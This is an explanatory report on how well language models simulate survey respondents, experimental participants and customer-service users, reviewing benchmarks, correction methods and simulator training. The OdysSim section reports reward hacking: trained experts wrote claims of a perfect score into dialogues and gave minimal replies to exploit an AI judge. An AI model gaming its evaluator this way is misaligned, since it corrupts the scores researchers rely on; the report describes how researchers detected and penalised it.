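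SimulacraBench's larger aim is to combine predictions with a small number of real interviews. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 refugees have a bank account. Researchers interview 200 of them at random and find that 58% have one, but the model had predicted 69% for those 200. The model's prediction was 11 points too high for this sample, so the researchers lower the overall estimate from 70% to 59%.

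This correction removes the model's average error, but how many interviews it saves depends on how well the model distinguishes individuals. If predictions and real answers have a correlation of $\rho$, and predictions are available for a very large population, then $n$ interviews can become worth at most about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

With the Columbia twins' correlation of 0.2, 100 interviews would be as accurate as 104, rising to 156 with a correlation of 0.6. The organisers hope to match the accuracy of an ordinary survey with far less fieldwork, but they would need much better individual predictions than the Columbia twins made.

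A Korean study suggests that the gains can be small in practice. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated answers with a survey of how Koreans use digital media. Simple averages of real answers became better estimates than the simulated answers at between 430 and 1,730 responses. With "shrinkage", which pulls noisy estimates towards more stable ones, this happened at between 250 and 860 responses. Using synthetic data in the shrinkage improved accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. A synthetic panel is therefore most likely to help with groups from which researchers can't get a few hundred answers, but trusting it without checking is also riskiest for these groups.

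### Security and privacy as a specialist subject

Park's customers also ask about specialist topics, where simulating even ordinary members of the public can be difficult. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, tested how well 12 models simulate what people think and do when their data is at risk. Security is rarely someone's goal when they use a website, so people often rely on habits and cues from the page.

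Their benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests based on 15 studies of real people:

- **Attitude** (4 tests) compares the distribution of answers to questionnaires about privacy and security.
- **Behaviour** (11 tests) repeats experiments in which a change to the situation affected what people did. In one, people gave away more sensitive information when they had explicit control over its publication.
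- **Coherence** (15 tests) checks relationships, such as whether people with stronger attitudes to security also intend to take more precautions.

Li and colleagues gave the models personas based on age, sex, education and income, and compared the combined results with the published ones. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Newer, larger and more capable models did not reliably do better, and sometimes did worse. Telling the models to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits, with limited attention and imperfect reasoning, improved the scores for every way of constructing personas. Some behaviour scores then rose above 95.

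These scores are difficult to interpret because of how the benchmark treats behaviour. It divides the rate of a behaviour in one condition by the rate in the other to get a ratio $r$, where anything above 1 is an effect in the published direction. For ratios from 1 to 100, the score is

$$50 + 50 \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}$$

This formula leaves out the size of the human effect. A simulator that shows no effect ($r = 1$) scores 50. If 70% of people disclose something on a casual website and 50% do so on a formal one, a simulator that reproduces those figures exactly scores only 54. To score above 95, a simulator has to make the behaviour more than 63 times as common in one condition as in the other, for example 95% against 1.5%. The benchmark therefore rewards simulators that give everyone the same bias, an error that makes simulated experiments misleading.

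A simulator also needs very little skill to average in the 50s. The attitude score falls to zero only when the simulated average is two standard deviations from the real one, so a simulator that is half a standard deviation off scores 75. On the correlation tests, predicting no relationship scores 50 if the real correlation is 0.25. A simulator with those results and no effects on behaviour would average about 53 over the 30 tests.

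Low behaviour scores on SP-ABCBench mean that effects were weak, absent or reversed, so the benchmark is reasonable evidence that chat models are unreliable on this subject. But it is poor evidence that progress has stalled, because a newer model could lose points by producing smaller and more realistic effects. Successive OpenAI models clearly improved on ordinary survey questions, where the scoring doesn't have this problem.

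### How large is the drop?

The evidence on groups shows smaller drops in accuracy than Park's figures, which imply that accuracy roughly halves between the general public and niche populations. In SimBench, leading models lost fewer than five points on average when they predicted particular groups instead of everyone. Accuracy differs more between countries. On a question that splits people 60/40, Claude Fable 5.2's results in Bang and colleagues' tests imply a typical error of about 7 points on recent polls, mostly from the US and Western Europe, and 12 on older surveys from Africa and Latin America.

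Both comparisons measure errors in the percentages predicted for a group, while Park seems to have meant how often a model predicts individuals' answers correctly. A misleading stereotype could make a model do worse than chance on some questions, but is unlikely to do so across a whole survey, so his figure is probably lower because of harder questions as well as the population.

He also claims that specially trained models fix the problem. Ratto compared leading models with surveys, not with behaviour models, so that study doesn't test his claim. The results for behaviour models are mixed. Training helped SubPOP's models even with new groups, but it did little to make Socrates equally accurate for all groups. A model can learn about a small group only if the training data contains relevant answers, so a company with good private data on, say, nurses could have an advantage in simulating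 them.

### Does a simulated poll measure anything?

All these tests treat the human survey as the right answer. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, questions this in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), asking, "Are polls measurements or forecasts?" A measurement needs something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts an outcome that hasn't happened yet, such as the number of votes a candidate will receive. The percentage of people who "would vote" for the candidate today is much less definite than a count of ballots.

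Recht sees nothing wrong with forecasting from a model without talking to anyone. Pollsters already rely on models to adjust their results, because they can't get truly random samples and many people don't respond. But Recht doubts that simulated people can measure public opinion, and he finds it unclear what even a real poll measures. Pew found that synthetic and human samples differ, and he asks which one is right and whether we should trust an online panel.

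His question matters most for hard-to-reach groups, because the few members who answer surveys may be unlike the rest. Some of the difference between a simulator's results and a survey's could then come from errors in the survey, but that doesn't make the simulator right. Even if a simulated poll doesn't measure anything, it can be useful to someone who wants to know what a real survey would find, as long as its forecasts are accurate.

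Election results can be used to check synthetic polls without relying on surveys. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared synthetic polls with the results of 14 races. Their typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points, against 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Random samples of about 145 and 244 voters would have the same typical errors, since an error in the margin is twice the error in a candidate's share of the vote. With only 14 races, the difference could be due to chance. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human surveys.

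By this standard, the synthetic polls were worse than real ones but still useful. Researchers can rarely test forecasts about small groups this way. No official count records what Syrian refugees or South African job seekers think, so the only way to check a forecast about them is to ask them.

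## Predicting the results of experiments

Campaign planners usually want to know which message would change people's minds, so a simulator has to predict treatment effects as well as current opinion. GPT-4, a chat model without special training for this, was about as good as groups of human forecasters at predicting which treatments in American survey experiments would have larger effects. But the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Other research suggests that a simulator can give realistic answers and still get effects badly wrong.

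### Seventy American survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans for *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026). The researchers who ran the experiments had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. The experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. Robb Willer, a co-author of the paper, also worked on Park's study of 1,052 Americans and holds equity in Simile.

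Ashokkumar and colleagues described a hypothetical American to GPT-4 and asked how that person would answer the survey question after seeing the same text as one group of participants. They repeated this for a representative range of people and each version of the text, then compared the average answers for each version. For example, if the simulated people who read a message averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale and those who didn't averaged 4.2, the predicted effect would be 0.4 points.

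Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues first circulated *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* as a working paper in 2024. That version reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, based on slightly different data (476 effects and 105,165 participants).

GPT-4's training data could have included the results of published studies, so the researchers separately checked the studies not published or posted online before that data ended. In the working paper, the correlation for these was 0.90, so memorization can't explain the result. Hullman and colleagues point out that in a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants, only this study also compared the model's predictions for new experiments with human predictions.

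GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are fairly hard to match because averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their individual mistakes. Combining GPT-4's predictions with the human ones was more accurate than either alone, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", which compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower than for the 70 experiments, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are probably harder to predict because their treatments often have the same aim, such as getting people vaccinated, and differ little in how well they work. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, so a forecaster could get a high correlation partly by telling strong treatments from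 weak ones, or treatments that raise an answer from those that lower it.

### The right order but the wrong size

A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. If a message raises support by 3 points, a prediction of 6 points is off by 3, the same error as predicting no effect.

The exaggeration has several possible causes. Real participants may skim a message or may have made up their minds long ago, while a prompt makes the message prominent to the model. Simulated people also vary too little, so a message that persuades one may persuade nearly all of them.

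Exaggerated effects are a serious problem for planning a study, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For a yes/no question that divides people about evenly, an experiment needs about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. If the real effect is 3 points, it needs about 4,400.

To help someone choose between messages, including harmful ones, a model only needs to rank them correctly. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

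*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) suggests that GPT-4's errors may be too irregular to correct by simply halving the effects it predicts. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between original and simulated effects in this research at roughly 0.5, well below the 0.85 for the survey experiments.

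GPT-4 also produced many false alarms, showing a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none. Too little variety in its answers makes such mistakes more likely, because the same difference between two averages is more likely to be significant when the answers within each group vary less. The original studies may have missed some real effects, but probably not that many.

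The topic of the experiment also matters. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects that Cui and colleagues reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for sensitive topics such as race and gender.

### What this means for chat models and behaviour models

Park considers randomised trials the most important data for training a simulator. The Nature study weakens the case that a simulator needs such training to be useful. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained as a general assistant, yet its predictions correlated highly with the experiments' results. So did those of well-known open models.

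Hullman and colleagues write that the 70 experiments come from a National Science Foundation initiative. Socrates was also trained on experiments the foundation funded, but its main results concern people's answers rather than treatment effects, so they don't show whether it would predict those effects better than GPT-4. In the Swedish vaccination trial, models trained on other studies predicted the effect of a payment badly. That test was much harder because it measured what people did, but it shows that training on experiments doesn't guarantee good predictions of effects.

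The chat models of late 2026 are harder to test than earlier ones. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Luke Hewitt explains that newer models have more of the published studies in their training data, and some can search the web for the results. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

### More realistic answers, but not more accurate effects

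Researchers often have no real experiment to test a predicted effect against, so they check whether the simulated answers look like human ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this is a good substitute. Their data came from an experiment where 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. The interventions included reading about the scientific consensus and writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, people got planted by doing a tedious task.

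Li and Ji had three small chat models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate every participant. They measured realism mainly by the mean absolute error for individuals, which they compared with the error in predicted effects. All outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Error in individual answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of regression | 23.0 and 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
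| Chat models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Chat models, shown six similar people's answers | 22.8 to 25.0 | higher than with the basic prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Chat models, told to reason from values to behaviour | mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

With the basic prompt, the chat models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' when predicting individuals, but 2.10 times as large when predicting the interventions' effects. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji trained them on other participants from each condition, including people who had received the interventions, while the chat models had to predict those people's reactions from the text alone.

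The comparison between prompts is more useful to someone choosing a simulator. Li and Ji picked the prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Showing the models six similar people's answers gave the lowest error for individuals in all three models, so such a researcher would have chosen that prompt. But it made predictions of the intervention effects much less accurate, especially for tree planting, where Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking for reasoning reduced the error in predicted effects in 8 of 9 cases.

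An error of 44 points is surprising because the six examples came from people in the same country and condition, so a model that just copied the average of the examples should have come fairly close to the real effect. Li and Ji don't explain the error.

Tree planting shows how the error for individuals can hide a mistake like this. With the basic prompt, the chat models were off by 41 to 43 points per person, and the regressions were about as far off, which suggests that many people planted either very few trees or nearly all eight. Suppose half of the people in every condition plant none (a score of 0) and half plant all eight (a score of 100), so the intervention has no effect. The table compares two simulators in this case.

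| Simulator | Predicts without the intervention | Predicts with it | Error for individuals | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intervention | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Expects it to persuade everyone | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Both have the same error for individuals, but the second is wrong about the effect by the entire length of the scale.

Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). Noise in the human results may partly explain why it was so low, since each country had only about 80 people per condition on average. If tree-planting scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the measured effect in one country would typically be off by about 6 points, which would hide some of any real link. Still, the link is too weak for a researcher to rely on. Li and Ji found similar problems in two other climate experiments,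 covering 12 and 27 countries.

The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between tree planting and belief in climate change was 0.11 among real participants, 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulations with the basic prompt, and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The reasoning prompt also gave the most accurate predicted effects, so the exaggerated link can't be the main source of error.

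Li and Ji then rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting didn't change consistently. GPT-4o mini seems to have learned more about how arguments change opinions than about how they change behaviour.

These results are consistent with the Nature study, which found that GPT-4 predicted the order of effects well but their size badly. Li and Ji measured errors in size, used weaker models on a single topic, and didn't test frontier or behaviour models. They recommend using simulated effects to decide which interventions to test on people, and checking those effects against similar experiments where possible.

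### Correcting a simulation with a smaller human sample

Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulated effect can't be trusted solely because simulated answers matched human answers in earlier studies, however closely. If the model's errors with and without an intervention differ even slightly, that difference biases the predicted effect. They describe a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals based on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

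The alternative is to run a smaller human experiment and use it to correct the simulation, just as a few hundred interviews could correct predictions about refugees. Suppose a city shows a leaflet about its planned tram line to 200 randomly chosen residents but not to 200 others. It also uses a model to predict how all 400 will answer, and how 10,000 other residents would answer with and without the leaflet.

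| Support for the tram line | With leaflet | Without leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the 400 | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| Predicted answers of the same 400 | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Predicted answers of 10,000 others | 75% | 62% | 13 points |

The model exaggerates the effect in both samples. But its predicted effect is 4 points larger among the 400 than among the 10,000, which suggests that by chance the leaflet group contained more people who were likely to support the tram anyway. The real experiment probably overstates the effect for the same reason. The correction subtracts some of this difference from the human result:

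$$\text{corrected effect} = 6 - \lambda(17 - 13)$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the model's predictions match people's real answers, and software can choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, $\lambda$ should be close to 0, which keeps the corrected effect close to the human result of 6 points. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the corrected effect is 4 points. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 2 points, which is the simulated effect of 13 points minus the model's error of 11 among the 400.

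The method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require the model to be accurate or unbiased. It does rely on some other assumptions:

- The simulated people come from the same population as the human participants, or the researchers reweight them to match. If the 400 are all students, the correction may not hold for pensioners.
- The model hasn't trained on the participants' answers. Otherwise it would predict them better than other people's, and the correction would underestimate its errors.
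- The human sample is large enough to measure the model's errors. The statistical guarantees apply to large samples, and any single corrected result can still be wrong by chance.

The correction also can't fix problems in the human experiment itself, such as participants who misunderstand the question.

As with surveys, the gain in precision depends on how well the model distinguishes individuals, and gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones. At best, the combination was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. In two large social surveys, adding predictions to 100 human responses improved precision by no more than 14 extra human responses would have.

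*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) argues that experimenters can benefit from AI predictions without new statistical methods. For example, an experimenter testing a leaflet can use AI to predict each participant's answer before showing anyone the leaflet, then adjust for that prediction in an ordinary regression, as they would for age. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when different corrections improve precision, and provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

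Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's errors still needs the model. Often the human answers will be enough by themselves. Correcting the model's errors is more likely to be worthwhile when participants are expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in trials of health interventions.

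## Simulated users in conversation

Surveys and experiments usually limit people to a few possible answers, but in a conversation a simulator has to decide what to say, how much to reveal and when to give up. Companies use simulated users mainly to test AI agents, assistants that can take actions such as changing a flight booking. One model plays the customer and the agent tries to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with people and found that the simulated ones were easier to deal with, which made the agent seem better than it was.

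### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

The study used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. In one task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 Americans to play the customers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, and the participants rated the agent after each conversation. Then 31 models played the same customers with the same agent.

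The researchers combined the results into the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100:

- **Communication style**, such as the length of messages and how many are polite.
- **Information**, meaning how much detail customers give and how early.
- **Clarification**, such as how often they express doubt or ask questions.
- **Reaction**, meaning how often they show emotion, make accusations or try another approach.
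- **Success rate**, meaning whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty.
- **Ratings**, meaning how closely the simulator's opinion of the agent matches people's.

For the first four, software counts words and patterns in the customer's messages. If a feature has an average of $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

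GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of 48. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

### Why simulated customers are easier

About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer was returning an air purifier and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences. GPT-4o finished the task in three messages, and the participant needed eight.

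People also push back more than simulated users do. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking and the participant repeated "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and told the agent to add bags to a booking that didn't match the trip it had asked about.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of them. A company that tests its agent only on simulated customers could therefore overestimate how well it will do with real ones. Even the human figure may be too high, because the participants were playing a role and had no real problem, such as lost money or a missed flight, to be angry about.

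Simulated customers also give more favourable ratings than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic check, which looks at whether the agent left the database in the right state, often disagreed with the participants too. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. That doesn't make the check wrong, because a customer can't see every mistake in a database. But it does mean that passing the check and satisfying the customer are different things.

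### More capable models and specialised ones

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. OpenAI's models improved over time, but Google's and Anthropic's did not, as these index scores show:

| Company | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 62.1 | GPT-5.1: 73.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 61.8 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |

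By contrast, newer chat models are clearly better than older ones at predicting how groups answer surveys. A model may be able to describe customers accurately and still write like an assistant when asked to play one. None of the models tested here is still among the most capable.

Special training didn't solve the problem either. The four models that other teams had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models struggled to follow a complicated role. One, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

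UserLM-8B does much better on the kind of conversation it was trained on, in which ordinary people ask a chatbot for help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the spread of simulated and real users' behaviour in such chats, with lower scores being closer to real users. For coding, UserLM-8B scored 0.505, GPT-5.4 scored 0.627 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.676, while real users scored 0.321. The gap between UserLM-8B and the chat models was larger for writing, where UserLM-8B scored 0.454 and the GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored at least 0.664. So whether a specialised simulator beats a chat model depends partly on whether the test resembles the simulator's training data.

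### Prompts based on real users

Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people, and its overall index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Describing a real person's habits to a model seems to work better than asking it to behave like a human in general. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn real chatbot users' messages into instructions describing each user's habits, such as repeating words for emphasis, with examples from that user. They simulated 600 real conversations and asked a GPT-4o judge whether the simulated user matched the real one on five aspects of behaviour. The instructions raised the match rate from 24.2% to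 45.3% overall, and from 6.2% to 26.2% for writing style alone.

The improvement may be smaller for new conversations, because GPT-4o wrote some of the prompt's instructions after reading the conversation being simulated. Zhu and colleagues removed examples taken from that conversation so that the prompt wouldn't contain the answers, but they kept the instructions.

When they gave such profiles to simulated τ-bench customers, the agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shopping tasks. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated customers are usually too easy. However, the change depended on the model playing the customer, ranging from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3.

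### How OSim-8B learned to play people

Much of the team behind the index also trained a simulator, OSim-8B, which BehaviorBench includes in its ranking. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, describe three steps:

1. They took a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters and continued its training on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including Reddit discussions and chatbot conversations. If a source didn't describe the speaker, a language model wrote a description from the first 60% of the conversation.
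2. They trained a separate "expert" for each of 23 tests by reinforcement learning. The expert tries several responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On many tests, another language model acted as the judge and gave the scores.
3. They collected the experts' best responses and trained the model from step 1 on them.

Some experts learned to exploit the judge. In a test of social skills, one expert wrote in the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. The researchers detected this kind of cheating in 20% to 25% of its outputs before they added a penalty. When the judge deducted points for errors, experts wrote short replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong.

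OSim-8B scored 75.4 on the User-Sim Index, almost level with DeepSeek-V3.1 and well above the four earlier specialised models. It scored 93.2 for reaction, close to the 93.5 for people, but only 46.4 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. When OSim-8B played the user, the agent's success rates were also further from those with human users than when DeepSeek did. The ordinary Qwen3 assistant of the same size scored 71.4, so the training added four points.

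*MIMESIS* also tested OSim-8B on five of the tests used in *OdysSim* and got very different results on some of them. The table compares OSim-8B with the best general-purpose chat model in each paper.

| Test | Best chat model in *OdysSim* | OSim-8B in *OdysSim* | Best chat model in *MIMESIS* | OSim-8B in *MIMESIS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLLM | 72.1 | 90.1 | 67.0 | 93.3 |
| MirrorBench | 63.7 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 66.0 |
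| Humanual-Chat | 28.2 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 23.2 |
| SimArena-Doc | 83.7 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 57.5 |
| Sotopia-Hard | 32.4 | 49.2 | 70.9 | 39.1 |

In *MIMESIS* (2026), OSim-8B kept its lead over the chat models on two tests but fell far behind them on the other three. The chat models there include the newer Claude Opus 5, but that can't explain all of the change. GPT-5.5 is in both papers, and its score on Sotopia-Hard, a test of social skills, rose from 31.9 in *OdysSim* to 70.9 in *MIMESIS*, so the two papers must have run or scored that test differently. *OdysSim* also used the same judge to train OSim-8B's experts and to score OSim-8B, so some of the model's lead in that paper may come from having learned to give responses that the judge scores highly.

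The newer behaviour model in *MIMESIS*, which has 9 billion parameters, beat Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on all four conversation tests in the table, but not on Sotopia-Hard. Small models trained on human behaviour can therefore beat current chat models at imitating users, at least on tests like these.

The *OdysSim* results also suggest that a simulator doesn't have to start from a base model. Training the Qwen3 assistant directly on the experts' responses gave an average of 66.0 over the 23 tests, compared with 64.6 for OSim-8B and 65.5 for Claude Opus 4.7. This further training seems to have restored enough of whatever post-training had removed, at least for these tests.

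### Rewarding a model for passing as a person

Most training methods reward a simulator for matching what a person said. But the same person could have said many other things, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded a model when a judge couldn't tell its reply from the real one (*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, 2026).

They first fine-tuned the assistant Qwen3-8B on real users' messages. In the next stage, a much larger Qwen model saw a user's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one from the user and one from the simulator. It gave a score $s$ from 1 (the user's reply looks real) to 7 (the simulator's does). The reward was

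$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 3 earns a reward of 0.33, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's has probably exploited the judge, as happened in early experiments.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply. The table shows how often people picked the simulator's instead.

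| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real messages | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded for fooling the judge | 57% | 50% |

The new reward helped on chatbot conversations, but on Reddit it was no better than rewarding similar content. A perfect simulator would score 50%, so a score of 57% means the simulator's replies fitted people's idea of a real user better than the real user's replies did.

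A simulator could pass this test while predicting very little of what people said. On a separate measure of how well a reply covers the content of the real one, the simulator scored about 5% for chatbot conversations and 3% for Reddit. In one example, the real user changed the subject, while every model continued with the old one. GPT-5, a chat model, covered more of what people had said on Reddit than the simulator did, but its long, careful replies made it worse at passing as a person.

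### Persimmon and the meaning of 50%

Humans&, an AI company, uses a similar test for Persimmon, its family of models from autumn 2026 for simulating people. A score of 50% means that the company's judge can't tell the model from a human. The company reports 48% for Persimmon Ultra and 18% for the first version.

The significance of the 48% score depends on the judge's skill, since a judge guessing at random would give any simulator 50%. In Wang and colleagues' study, simple imitation scored 49% with human judges on chatbot conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was generally better than those judges at spotting the simulators, so a model that passes with one judge can fail with another. Humans& chose both the test and the judge, so its figure is useful for comparing versions of Persimmon but not for comparing Persimmon with other simulators.

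Even a perfect judge can't show whether a simulator predicts individuals. Suppose an airline offers customers a voucher instead of a refund, and 60% accept. If nothing in the conversation hints at the decision, the judge couldn't tell real customers from a simulator that writes realistically and accepts at random 60% of the time. But that simulator would match individual customers' decisions only 52% of the time, like the random draws in the tram example. Another simulator might predict every decision correctly but fail the test because it writes like an assistant. An airline that wants to know which customers will refuse would need the second simulator.

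### A claimed 95% on the User-Sim Index

In October 2026, a claimed score of 95% on the User-Sim Index led to a dispute. People score only 92.7, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more humanlike than real people. The three groups of participants differed partly by chance, so a simulator close to their overall average can resemble each group more than the groups resemble each other.

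The formula also shows how far surface features alone can raise the score. Suppose someone adjusted DeepSeek-V3.1's messages until all four scores based on word counts reached 100, with no change in its ratings or the agent's success rate. Those two scores are 74.3 and 88.1, so the index would be

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 74.3 + 88.1}{6} = 93.7$$

This is already higher than the human score. Zhou and colleagues leave out the ratings when a model has none, and without the ratings the result would be 97.6.

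Many of these adjustments would require no understanding of customers. A program could delete "please" and "thanks" from two-thirds of GPT-4o's polite messages, remove its dashes and add complaints to the right share of messages. The index compares averages, so a complaint at a random moment counts as much as one that follows the agent's mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their reaction score doesn't check what a customer was reacting to. These edits would probably also change how often the agent succeeds, which could lower the index score again.

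A high score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict what a customer will do. To test that, researchers would have to stop real conversations partway through and have the simulator predict whether each customer accepts the offer, argues or leaves. Zhou and colleagues recommend a simpler check for companies that only want to choose the better of two agents. People do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with both agents, and the company sees whether the agent that did better with the simulator also does better with people.
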